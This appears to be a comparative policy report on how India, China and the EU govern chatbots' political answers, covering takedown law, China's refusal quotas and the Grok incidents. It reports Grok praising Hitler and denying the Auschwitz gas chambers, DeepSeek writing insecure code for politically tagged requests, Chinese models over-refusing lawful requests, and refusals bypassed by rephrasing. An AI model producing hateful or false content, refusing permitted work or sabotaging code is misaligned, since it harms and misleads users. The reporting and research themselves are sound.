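X challenged the system in the Karnataka High Court in March 2025. It argued that section 79(3)(b) only describes how a company loses its protection, and that officials who want to block content must use section 69A and its safeguards. Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the case that September. He held, among other things, that the constitution's guarantee of free speech belongs to citizens and that a foreign company cannot invoke it. A foreign chatbot provider would face the same obstacle, although an Indian user could still bring a claim.

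X and DigiPub, an association of online news publishers, both appealed. The government then asked the Supreme Court to take over their cases and two from Bombay, and on 22 July 2026 the court stayed all four, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026) reports that the government wants the Supreme Court to decide whether section 79(3)(b) is constitutional. On 11 September the Bombay court adjourned its two cases without setting a new date, according to Benwal's *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (2026).

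X's appeal is therefore still undecided, and the notices continue. In August, X also asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction to join the Sahyog portal (LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026)).

Officials can use these tools on Grok's public replies on X, as on any other post, but very few of the tools work on private chats. The government could presumably block a chatbot entirely under Section 69A, which it has used to block whole apps, including TikTok in 2020.

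### The rules on synthetic content

Since 20 February 2026 the IT Rules have regulated AI-generated content directly. Services that let people create it must label it clearly and embed metadata that helps to trace it, and large social networks must ask users to declare it. These duties cover audio, images and video that portray a person or event in a way that people would probably take for genuine.

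That definition covers a cloned recording of Modi's voice but not a typed answer about him, however false or insulting. A chatbot that reads its answer aloud in a lifelike voice is harder to classify, since listeners might mistake the voice for a person's even though it imitates nobody in particular.

The same amendments cut the time for obeying a court order or a government notice from 36 hours to three. This deadline applies to unlawful content of any kind, including text, though press coverage often ties it to deepfakes. X would have three hours to remove a written reply by Grok after a valid notice, even though it would not have to label the reply as synthetic. That is very little time to check whether an accusation against a minister is true, and a company that is unsure will usually delete the reply.

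In August 2026, The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) reported that the ministry was proposing labels, a cut in the takedown deadline from 36 hours to three, and a two-hour limit for complaints about nudity or impersonation. All of these had been in force since February. The article also reproduces a news agency's post, attributed to the ministry, which says the rules "have mandated" labelling and the deadline "has been reduced". The newspaper probably mistook existing rules for a proposal. The article mentions AI-generated text only in a list of the ministry's concerns, so it is no evidence that the definition now covers written answers.

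### Pressure on platforms in late 2026

The government's main disputes with technology companies in the second half of 2026 were about social networks, and officials took no measures in them against chatbots' answers. In early August Facebook removed a video in which Modi addressed students, and restored it after five or six hours. Meta blamed a technical error and apologised. Parliament's committee on information technology gave Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, three days to apologise personally or risk losing the company's safe harbour. The committee's chairman, the BJP politician Nishikant Dubey, predicted a "flood" of criminal complaints if Zuckerberg refused.

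The committee could only recommend this, as The Pioneer's *PM's video removed from FB* (2026) points out. The threat also had a weak legal basis, because the committee cited section 79(3), which deals with unlawful content, not the removal of a lawful video.

Government sources soon said that Zuckerberg had apologised, but their accounts differ on what for. The Hitavada's *Zuckerberg apologises over removal of Modi’s FB post* (2026) reports that he apologised for the removal of Modi's post. Free Press Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg Apologises Over CSAM, Deepfake Content And Meta Platform Errors* (2026) reports that he apologised for child sexual abuse material, deepfakes and platform errors.

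In October, opposition parties and a pressure group called the Cockroach Janta Party organised protests in Delhi. They demanded that the chief election commissioner resign over the alleged removal of 130 million people from the electoral rolls. On 8 October the ministry advised large social networks to prioritise complaints from the police and other authorised bodies about unlawful content connected with the protests, and to label synthetic material that purported to show the protests (Business Standard's *Govt asks social media firms to act on unlawful content* (2026)).

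In a separate advisory dated 10 October, the ministry went further and asked Meta to make sure that its recommendation systems did not expose users disproportionately to "a single or limited set of narratives". Ministry sources told the news agency PTI that Meta's algorithms seemed to favour one kind of content (Free Press Journal, *Centre Asks Meta To Review Instagram, Facebook Algorithms To Curb Misleading Content*, 2026). A request for varied sources can be reasonable, but the government making this one was itself the target of the protests.

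*Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026), by the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in, presents that month's restrictions on posts as an extension of the police crackdown on the streets. At the end of October, a senior official said that the IT ministry was not issuing takedown orders (Hindustan Times, *Takedown orders not issued by Meity*, 2026). This may well be true, but it doesn't rule out government takedown notices, because police forces and other departments can send them themselves.

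According to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026), the ministry later made a concession on openness in an advisory asking platforms to show affected users the government's takedown notices. The advisory, reported on 2 December, does not cover blocking orders under section 69A.

The proposal most relevant to chatbots emerged in November. Officials told Business Standard that they were considering ending the automatic safe harbour for platforms whose algorithms rank, promote or suppress users' posts (*Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms*, 2026). Messaging services that merely deliver content would keep it. The discussions are preliminary, and Parliament would have to amend the Act. The proposal concerns users' posts, so it would not directly change a chatbot's legal position. But if ordering other people's posts makes a company responsible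 for them, a company whose system writes the text would find it very hard to claim that it merely carries content.

### The case for intervention and the case against

The government's strongest argument concerns violence. In 2018 mobs in several Indian states killed people after rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. In its advisory of 8 October, the ministry warned that false or misleading material about the protests could incite violence. A chatbot that invents an attack on a temple or a mosque could do the same kind of harm, and Grok's mistake about communal violence shows that chatbots can state falsehoods about it as fact. False information about voting would also be a good reason to act before an election.

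Officials also appeal to accountability. One official behind the November proposal said that a company cannot escape liability if its algorithm decides what a user sees. This is a fair point about large companies that profit from content while denying responsibility for it, and it applies even more strongly to a company's own chatbot.

But these arguments do not justify what the government did about Gemini. Gemini's sentence about Modi reported an opinion that some scholars hold. It did not incite violence or misinform anyone about how to vote, and the minister identified no false statement in it. In the Grok case, officials at least had a narrower complaint, about abusive language, but they raised it in private and without stating a legal basis.

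Critics object to this vagueness more than to regulation itself. In the India chapter of the comparison by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, the political scientist Sangeeta Mahapatra calls the approach "regulation-on-the-go". She says the government regulates AI lightly to speed up its use but applies older speech laws heavy-handedly, and warns that this can lead to selective enforcement and the removal of lawful speech.

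There is some evidence that the government has treated chatbots selectively. Scroll cites reporting that Indian chatbots speaking as Hindu deities praised Modi, criticised his opponents and at times condoned violence. The Internet Governance Project notes that Krutrim, an Indian-made chatbot, gave answers full of errors without attracting the same attention as Gemini. A government mainly worried about violence and falsehood would have had at least as much reason to complain about these chatbots. These examples all suggest selectivity, but two or three can't prove a policy.

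### How much of this is binding law?

Very little Indian law targets what chatbots write about politicians. The advisory of March 2024 comes closest, but its legal force is doubtful. The synthetic-content rules are binding but don't cover plain text. That leaves general laws such as the criminal code, which punishes defamation and the promotion of enmity between religious groups. A prosecutor could try to apply either offence to a company or to a user who spreads an answer. The government can also block an entire service under section 69A if one of the listed grounds applies. No Indian court appears to have used any of these laws against a chatbot's answer about a leader.

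A company that operates in India still has good reasons to give in, because the police can question its employees and it often has other businesses that need official approval. Musk said in April 2023 that he would rather comply with Indian law than see his staff go to jail. X has since gone to court over takedown notices, where it could at least argue about a statute, but it has much less to challenge when officials call informally about Grok's language.

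## How does China control political answers before a chatbot is released?

The Chinese government regulates a chatbot's political answers before release, whereas Indian officials complained about answers from Gemini and Grok after users had shared them. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the mainland public must first test it on political questions, report the results and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator.

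### What the law demands, and of whom

The main regulation is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, harmony and patriotism. It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also prohibits ethnic hatred, discrimination and "fake and harmful information". The Measures define none of these terms, so companies have to guess how officials will interpret them.

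Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and submit a filing. This almost certainly covers general chatbots. An earlier draft would have required a government review of every model and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the final version dropped both provisions, according to The Decoder.

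The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt. A Chinese company could therefore run a chatbot exclusively for users abroad without filing it, although other Chinese laws would still apply. A company that builds one model for both markets has a good commercial reason to make that model pass the domestic tests.

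The rules also apply to services offered from abroad. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it. Ge Chen, a legal scholar who wrote the China chapter in Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues' comparison, calls the result a de facto ban on most foreign models, including ChatGPT.

A filing works much like a licence. The provider can assess itself or hire an outside firm. If it assesses itself, at least three responsible people normally sign the report, including the company's legal representative. The CAC then runs its own checks. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes a Carnegie Endowment account of special CAC teams that audited models, focusing strongly on their answers to politically sensitive questions. By November 2025,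 611 services and 306 apps had completed the process.

After launch, the provider must still stop illegal content and correct the model. If it finds a user doing something illegal with the chatbot, it must also warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the matter. Between April and July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. According to the CAC, which Pan and Xu quote, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and the technology company 360 got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Penalties come from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Amendments in force since January 2026 raised that law's maximum fines.

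### The standard behind the filing

TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, supplied a method for testing chatbots, which the Measures lack, in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek helped draft the new standard.

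Both versions list the same 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of the core socialist values and closely follow Article 4. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including their reputation and privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information.

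Screening starts with the training data. Before collecting text from a source, such as a website, the provider checks a sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider must not use the source. It checks again after collection, then filters the remaining text. A news site that regularly reports on Chinese dissidents could be excluded entirely, including its sports pages. The 2024 version of the rules also prohibited training on any information that China blocks. The 2025 version's chapter on training data omits that clause, but its other filters would probably remove much of the same material.

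Providers also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so providers choose the subjects of the other 7,500 or more.

The assessment itself has several parts, with the same pass marks in both versions:

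| What the provider tests | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | – | 4,000 items | 96% free of the risks, so at most 160 bad items |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% free of the risks |
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% free of the risks, so at most 100 bad answers |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused, so 285 or more |
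| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused, so 15 or fewer |

If a company tests all 500 questions in a bank instead of a sample, the model must refuse at least 475 of the forbidden questions and may refuse at most 25 of the permitted ones. The standard has three separate banks, although *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak-based institute for Asian studies, describes a single set of 2,000 questions with both limits.

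It is less clear how binding these numbers are. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and the 2025 version moved the limits on refusals into an appendix labelled "for reference". The 2024 version let a company report that it only partly met the requirements if it explained why. CEIAS argues that the standards are more than advice because companies need them to get approval. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard while its companies compete so hard and release models so quickly. They can both be right, because a company has good reason to take the tests seriously when it files but less reason to follow every data rule between filings.

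### Why a chatbot must also answer

Without the test on permitted questions, a company could pass with a chatbot that refused everything, because it would write nothing subversive and would get full marks on the forbidden questions. Such a chatbot would also be useless, and Article 3 of the Measures gives development and security equal weight.

The subjects of the permitted questions suggest that the government also wants people who ask about the country's history to get an answer, within limits set by the other tests. The questions must cover China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. These could simply be the subjects that a nervous company is most likely to block, but a state that wanted only silence on politics would not need chatbots to discuss its political system or its martyrs.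 The 2024 version also told providers to guide models towards "positive" content.

The test is easier to pass than it looks. Companies write their own questions, don't publish them, and need only 20 on each subject. In a bank of 500 questions, a model could refuse all 20 about martyrs and five others and still pass. The limit applies only to refusals, so a reply that praises government policy without addressing the question may well count as an answer.

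If the provider of a specialised chatbot, such as a medical one, leaves history out of the permitted questions, the provider must add history to the questions the chatbot has to refuse.

### Martyrs, Taiwan, Xinjiang and 1989

China's 2018 law on heroes and martyrs prohibits insulting them or denying their deeds, and since 2021 the criminal code has punished serious cases with up to three years in prison. So although a chatbot must answer most questions about revolutionary heroes, it can't freely pass on a historian's doubts about them.

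The standard's list of risks uses general terms such as separatism and national unity to cover Taiwan, Xinjiang, Tibet and the 1989 killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square, without naming any of them. The keyword lists probably name them, but companies keep those lists secret. The effects are easier to see in the chatbots' answers. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes tests in which DeepSeek's chatbot avoided questions about the massacre and the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, and deleted its own answers.

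Taiwan gets especially strict treatment. CEIAS asked each of four Chinese models 40 questions about Taiwan, on subjects from food to surveillance, and found that 81% of the answers substantially replaced the requested information with official positions. The share was 97.5% for Alibaba's Qwen and 50% for Zhipu's GLM-5. Asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

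*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model told researchers there was no evidence of detention camps in Xinjiang for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The same standard prohibits ethnic hatred and discrimination, so it could in principle protect Uyghurs from abuse by a chatbot. But its ban on undermining national unity gives companies a reason to suppress reports of what the state has done to Uyghurs.

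The security firm CrowdStrike found that including politically sensitive details in a coding request, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet, made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. CEIAS, which summarises this finding, notes that the coding tasks had nothing to do with politics.

### Refusal, omission and falsehood

Pan and Xu ran the best-known study of chatbots' political answers. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models in 2023 and 2025, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. They questioned every model in Chinese and all but one in English as well.

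In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3%. All models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language mattered less than country of origin.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed every key point. DeepSeek gave these about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they checked. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, did no worse than the Americans. The authors describe three patterns in these answers:

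- Disputing the question: one Chinese model said that no official information showed Wei Jingsheng to be a democracy activist.
- Leaving out the main point: asked about internet censorship, a model said that the government manages the internet according to law, and never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites.
- Inventing facts: a model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

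A refusal shows the reader that something is missing, but someone who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo has no reason to doubt the last answer. Still, that answer may be an ordinary error rather than censorship, since models also invent facts about people who rarely appear in their training data.

Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation caused the gap between Chinese and American models. General weakness in the Chinese models is a poor explanation, because the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the Measures took effect, but its university background may explain its openness just as well.

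The US government has run its own tests through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025, CAISI reported that three DeepSeek models had repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models had. The questions covered Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and there were 190 of them according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The overall share was still small for DeepSeek V3.1, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

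Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its questions, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 covered only capability and cost.

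### What newer models refuse

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated political censorship from general caution by changing only the place names and the word for the government in otherwise identical requests. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, each in three versions: one about China, one about a foreign democracy and one about an invented place. They tested ten models, including four current Chinese ones, Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6.

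In English, the Chinese models refused 86% of requests about China, 24% about the foreign country and 28.5% about the invented place. Kimi gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels. American models also refused more requests about China: 23%, compared with none about the foreign democracy. American models are therefore also cautious about China, but much less so than Chinese models.

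Liu and colleagues then compared statements of opinion with requests to organise other people. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors tolerate much criticism but suppress posts that could bring people together. The Chinese models showed a similar pattern, refusing 54% of requests to organise support for the government but 42% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. This fits the concern with "social mobilization" in Article 17.

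Still, 42% is a high refusal rate for mere criticism. Misclassification doesn't explain it, because three of the four models correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time when asked to classify it. Liu and colleagues think companies may refuse too much because officials punish a forbidden answer more severely than a needless refusal. That is plausible, especially since companies write their own questions for the test meant to catch needless refusals. But the experiment can't rule out training data or ordinary safety training as a cause.

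The Chinese models evaded the request without openly refusing it in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. An audit that counts only refusals would miss these replies.

CEIAS found a similar difference when it asked four Chinese models about 36 countries other than Taiwan. On the ten most sensitive topics, official Chinese positions displaced much of the answer in 24% of English replies and 59% of Mandarin ones. The share rose from 41% in English to 83% in Mandarin for Kimi K2.5 and from 8% to 62% for GLM-5, but stayed at about 14% for Qwen 3.5. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon turned to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. These numbers are rougher than those of Liu and colleagues because CEIAS asked each question once per language, used Anthropic's Claude to score the replies, and reached the models through a reseller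 that may have added its own instructions.

### The app, the filter and the weights

Censorship of a Chinese chatbot can happen in the app, in a filter on the company's servers or in the model itself. The app is often the strictest. In manual tests, Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot respond to some questions by suggesting a new topic and erasing the conversation. Their main figures don't include this, because they tested the models through programming interfaces rather than the apps.

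Those interfaces can also have filters. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) asked 19 models for help with claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of the 200 requests to Kimi K3 before the model could answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 18% of the requests about China, compared with 96% of harmless requests on other subjects.

Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them without the company's app or filters. Running a model this way removes only part of the censorship. Researchers who ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines still found censorship, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that it carried over to smaller models trained on R1's answers, a technique called distillation.

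Censorship doesn't always carry over when one model is trained on another's output. The American company CTGT trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. The DeepSeek model refused sensitive questions or gave answers that favoured the Chinese government. The new model didn't, and said there was evidence that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", Albergotti reports. CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship failed to transfer. It built its model for financial work, so perhaps the training material contained little politics.

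People can also get around many refusals by rephrasing the request. An automated search by Liu and colleagues recovered an answer in 74.5% of cases where Chinese models had first refused in English. Rephrasing helps little, though, if the user doesn't know that an answer is missing.

### The government's case, and who chooses the questions

The Chinese government presents these rules as a way to develop AI safely. Article 1 of the Interim Measures lists national security, the public interest and citizens' lawful rights among their purposes, and Article 3 provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) reports that, abroad, Beijing describes AI as a "public good for the international community". Much of the standard would be uncontroversial elsewhere. European regulators also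 worry about discrimination, privacy and false medical advice.

The political rules are much harder to defend. Protecting the nation's image is not a legitimate aim under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has not ratified. Chinese companies and users also can't expect a court to weigh free speech against the rules. Chen writes that no Chinese court judgment has ever cited or interpreted the constitution's guarantee of free speech.

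Defenders of the Chinese models have a better argument about the research, since most of these studies come from the United States or Europe and the researchers chose the questions. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented CAISI's first results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". CEIAS took the idea for its experiment from a report by Estonia's foreign intelligence service. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official uses CAISI's tests to argue for restrictions on Chinese models. He or she claims CAISI has found that each new model aligns more closely with the party, in English and other languages. CAISI's published figures for Kimi K2 Thinking, which was relatively open in English, don't fit that claim well.

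This objection is strongest against totals such as CAISI's, which depend on the questions asked and on which statements the evaluators count as party narratives. Pan and Xu deliberately chose subjects that China censors, so the refusal rates they report don't show how often Chinese models refuse political questions in general. A list of questions written in Beijing might make American models look bad too.

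The objection is much weaker against the experiment by Liu and colleagues, because each request served as its own comparison. The experiment also tested the American models on American politics. Its foreign cities included Washington and Atlanta, and the American models refused none of the requests about the United States.

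## What does European law do about chatbot statements on history, minorities and politicians?

In the European Union, the 27 member states decide which statements are illegal, and EU law governs how companies deal with those statements and with the wider risks of their services. Unlike China, the EU has no political test that a chatbot must pass before release, and no EU law lists opinions that a chatbot must refuse to express.

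### What counts as illegal depends on the country

A 2008 EU framework decision requires member states to punish public incitement to hatred or violence against racial, ethnic and religious groups, and denial of genocide when it is likely to stir up such hatred. Many states go beyond this minimum, and they differ most over insults to politicians.

| Statement | France | Germany | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
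| Denial of Nazi crimes | Up to one year in prison | Up to five years, if the denial could disturb the public peace | Up to three years; the same law covers communist crimes |
| Incitement to ethnic or religious hatred | Up to one year | Up to five years | Up to three years |
| Insults to politicians | A fine for publicly insulting the president or a minister | Up to three years, if the insult could seriously hamper the politician's public work | Up to three years for insulting the president, two for insulting a constitutional body |

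Memory laws also differ between countries. In 2018 Poland made it a crime to blame the Polish nation for Nazi crimes. It dropped the criminal penalty within months, after protests from Israel and the United States, but still allowed civil claims. A chatbot's provider could conceivably be sued in Poland if the chatbot described the part some Polish villagers played in wartime killings of Jews, even though mainstream scholarship supports that account.

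### The Digital Services Act, step by step

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. It defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or any member state's law that is compatible with EU law.

The first tool is an order under Article 9 of the DSA, which a national court or authority can use to tell a service to act against specific illegal items. The power to issue the order comes from national law, but the DSA sets out what it must contain, including its legal basis, the reasons, the location of the item and a territorial scope no wider than necessary. Such an order suits a public post by Grok, which has its own web address, better than an answer in a private chat, which has none.

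The second tool applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess their "systemic risks" every year, and also before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse and elections. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. Independent auditors check the assessments and measures, and the companies publish reports on both.

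The Commission enforces these duties. Its non-political case over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram shows the procedure. On 3 December 2026 it published preliminary findings against Meta, which can now read the file and reply in writing. The Commission can adopt a final decision and fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover only after this step, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta could then challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

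### How the Act reaches Grok and ChatGPT

X has counted as a very large platform since 2023. In July 2025 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that X therefore had to assess the risks of Grok, which is "integrated into X" (Euronews, 2025). It is doubtful that X can use the hosting exemption for Grok's words, but X has this duty either way.

X doesn't seem to have accepted the point. None of its three annual risk reports assesses Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle identifies three variants of Grok and argues that it is either part of X's service or a "related system", which Article 34 also covers. This is convincing for the account that replies publicly on X, but less so for the separate Grok app, which people can use without ever opening X. The Commission has not yet decided where the boundary lies.

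On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brought it under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* notes that no chatbot had been designated before. The extra duties apply from January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

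The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had about 159 million monthly users in the EU. It is unclear how far the designation covers ordinary chat, where the model may answer without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that chat could count as a related system. They add that even if it doesn't, the Commission can examine how the underlying model affects the information people get. Without a reading of this kind, the risk rules might cover an answer about a minister only if ChatGPT searched the web to produce it.

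### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates models as well as the products built on them. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

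The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly. The definition includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to "society as a whole" that can spread at scale, and the preamble mentions democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The code of practice that developers can use to show compliance is much narrower, with four risks that signatories must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. xAI signed only the chapter that contains this list. A model that deliberately steered millions of voters might well count as harmful manipulation, but a rude answer about a prime minister would not.

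The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

Under the preamble, regulators should also presume that a model inside a service with DSA risk duties meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless a significant risk emerges that the DSA doesn't cover. Grok's political replies on X therefore fall mainly under the DSA.

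Both laws require companies to reduce risks that lawful speech can contribute to, such as harm to elections. They don't require a company to suppress a lawful political answer, but they also don't specify exactly when a company has done enough to reduce those risks.

### Grok's posts of July 2025

In early July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok. Grok's published system prompt included a new instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in replies on X, suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white activism, and called itself "MechaHitler". In Polish, it called Prime Minister Donald Tusk a traitor and directed obscenities at him. Turkey restricted some of Grok's replies the same week, after it insulted the country's president.

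xAI removed the line and deleted posts. On 12 July it apologised and gave a fuller explanation, blaming a change to the code that supplied instructions to Grok's account on X. For 16 hours, the company said, old instructions had told Grok to be unafraid of offending the politically correct and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. When extremists wrote to it, Grok answered in kind. xAI said the underlying model was not at fault.

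Outsiders could not check this account, but it is plausible because the behaviour began and ended abruptly. If it is right, a few sentences of instructions were enough to make a mainstream chatbot write posts that several European countries could treat as crimes. Vergnolle also cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, which left few people to notice the problem.

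The Commission called xAI's representatives to a technical meeting (Kolodny, *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts*). *Twitter AI’s Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting* (Swindle, 2025) reports that Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, had asked for a formal inquiry. The Commission instead sent X a request for information on 19 September that included questions about Grok's antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online.

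### Poland's complaint

Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's minister for digital affairs, said on 9 July 2025 that he would report Grok to the Commission over its abuse of Polish politicians. He told a radio station that freedom of speech belongs to humans and not to artificial intelligence. He did not rule out shutting down X in Poland.

That remark leaves out readers' right to receive information. Insults to a prime minister are weaker grounds for intervention than praise for Hitler, because the European Court of Human Rights has held since *Lingens v. Austria* (1986) that politicians must tolerate more criticism than private individuals. Gawkowski's argument about scale was better, since a faulty instruction can produce abuse far faster than any individual user can.

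The Commission does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. In its public statements about Grok, it has singled out antisemitism, Holocaust denial and sexual images, but not the insults to Tusk. Poland has also had trouble setting up its own enforcement. In January 2026 President Karol Nawrocki vetoed a bill that would have given Polish regulators a procedure for blocking illegal content under the DSA, saying it threatened free speech.

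### The French criminal inquiry

On 17 November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for disinfection against typhus. Holocaust deniers have made this false claim for decades. More than a million people saw the post within days, according to The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*. DW reports that Grok later wrote that the post was wrong and had been deleted, and cited evidence that the gas chambers killed more than a million people.

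The Paris prosecutor began investigating X after a French member of parliament alleged that biased algorithms were distorting the platform, according to PBS News' *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*. The investigation expanded to include Holocaust denial in November 2025. Sexual deepfakes were added only in January 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France prosecutors investigate X over algorithm manipulation and Grok-generated harmful content*. Later coverage often doesn't distinguish between these steps.

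Police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, and Musk did not appear for questioning in April. On 6 May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers. She asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In France this status means a judge sees serious or consistent evidence against a suspect, but it is not a conviction or a decision to hold a trial.

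Most of the suspected offences listed by the Parquet de Paris (2026) concern data, sexual material and the running of the platform, but one is the denial of a crime against humanity "facilitated" by Grok. That wording does not specify who committed the offence. The judges may have to decide whether a company or its managers can be criminally responsible for a denial that no person wrote or, perhaps, intended. This is harder to establish than the civil claim against xAI in Hamburg, where the court's order required no fault.

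Musk has called the inquiry politically motivated. In a book that was about to appear in late August 2026, Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the Paris cybercrime section, still called for him to be placed under formal investigation (described in Noude (2026), *Elon Musk*). Her public call may make it easier to argue that the inquiry is biased, though the decision belongs to the judges.

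### The Commission's proceedings on Grok

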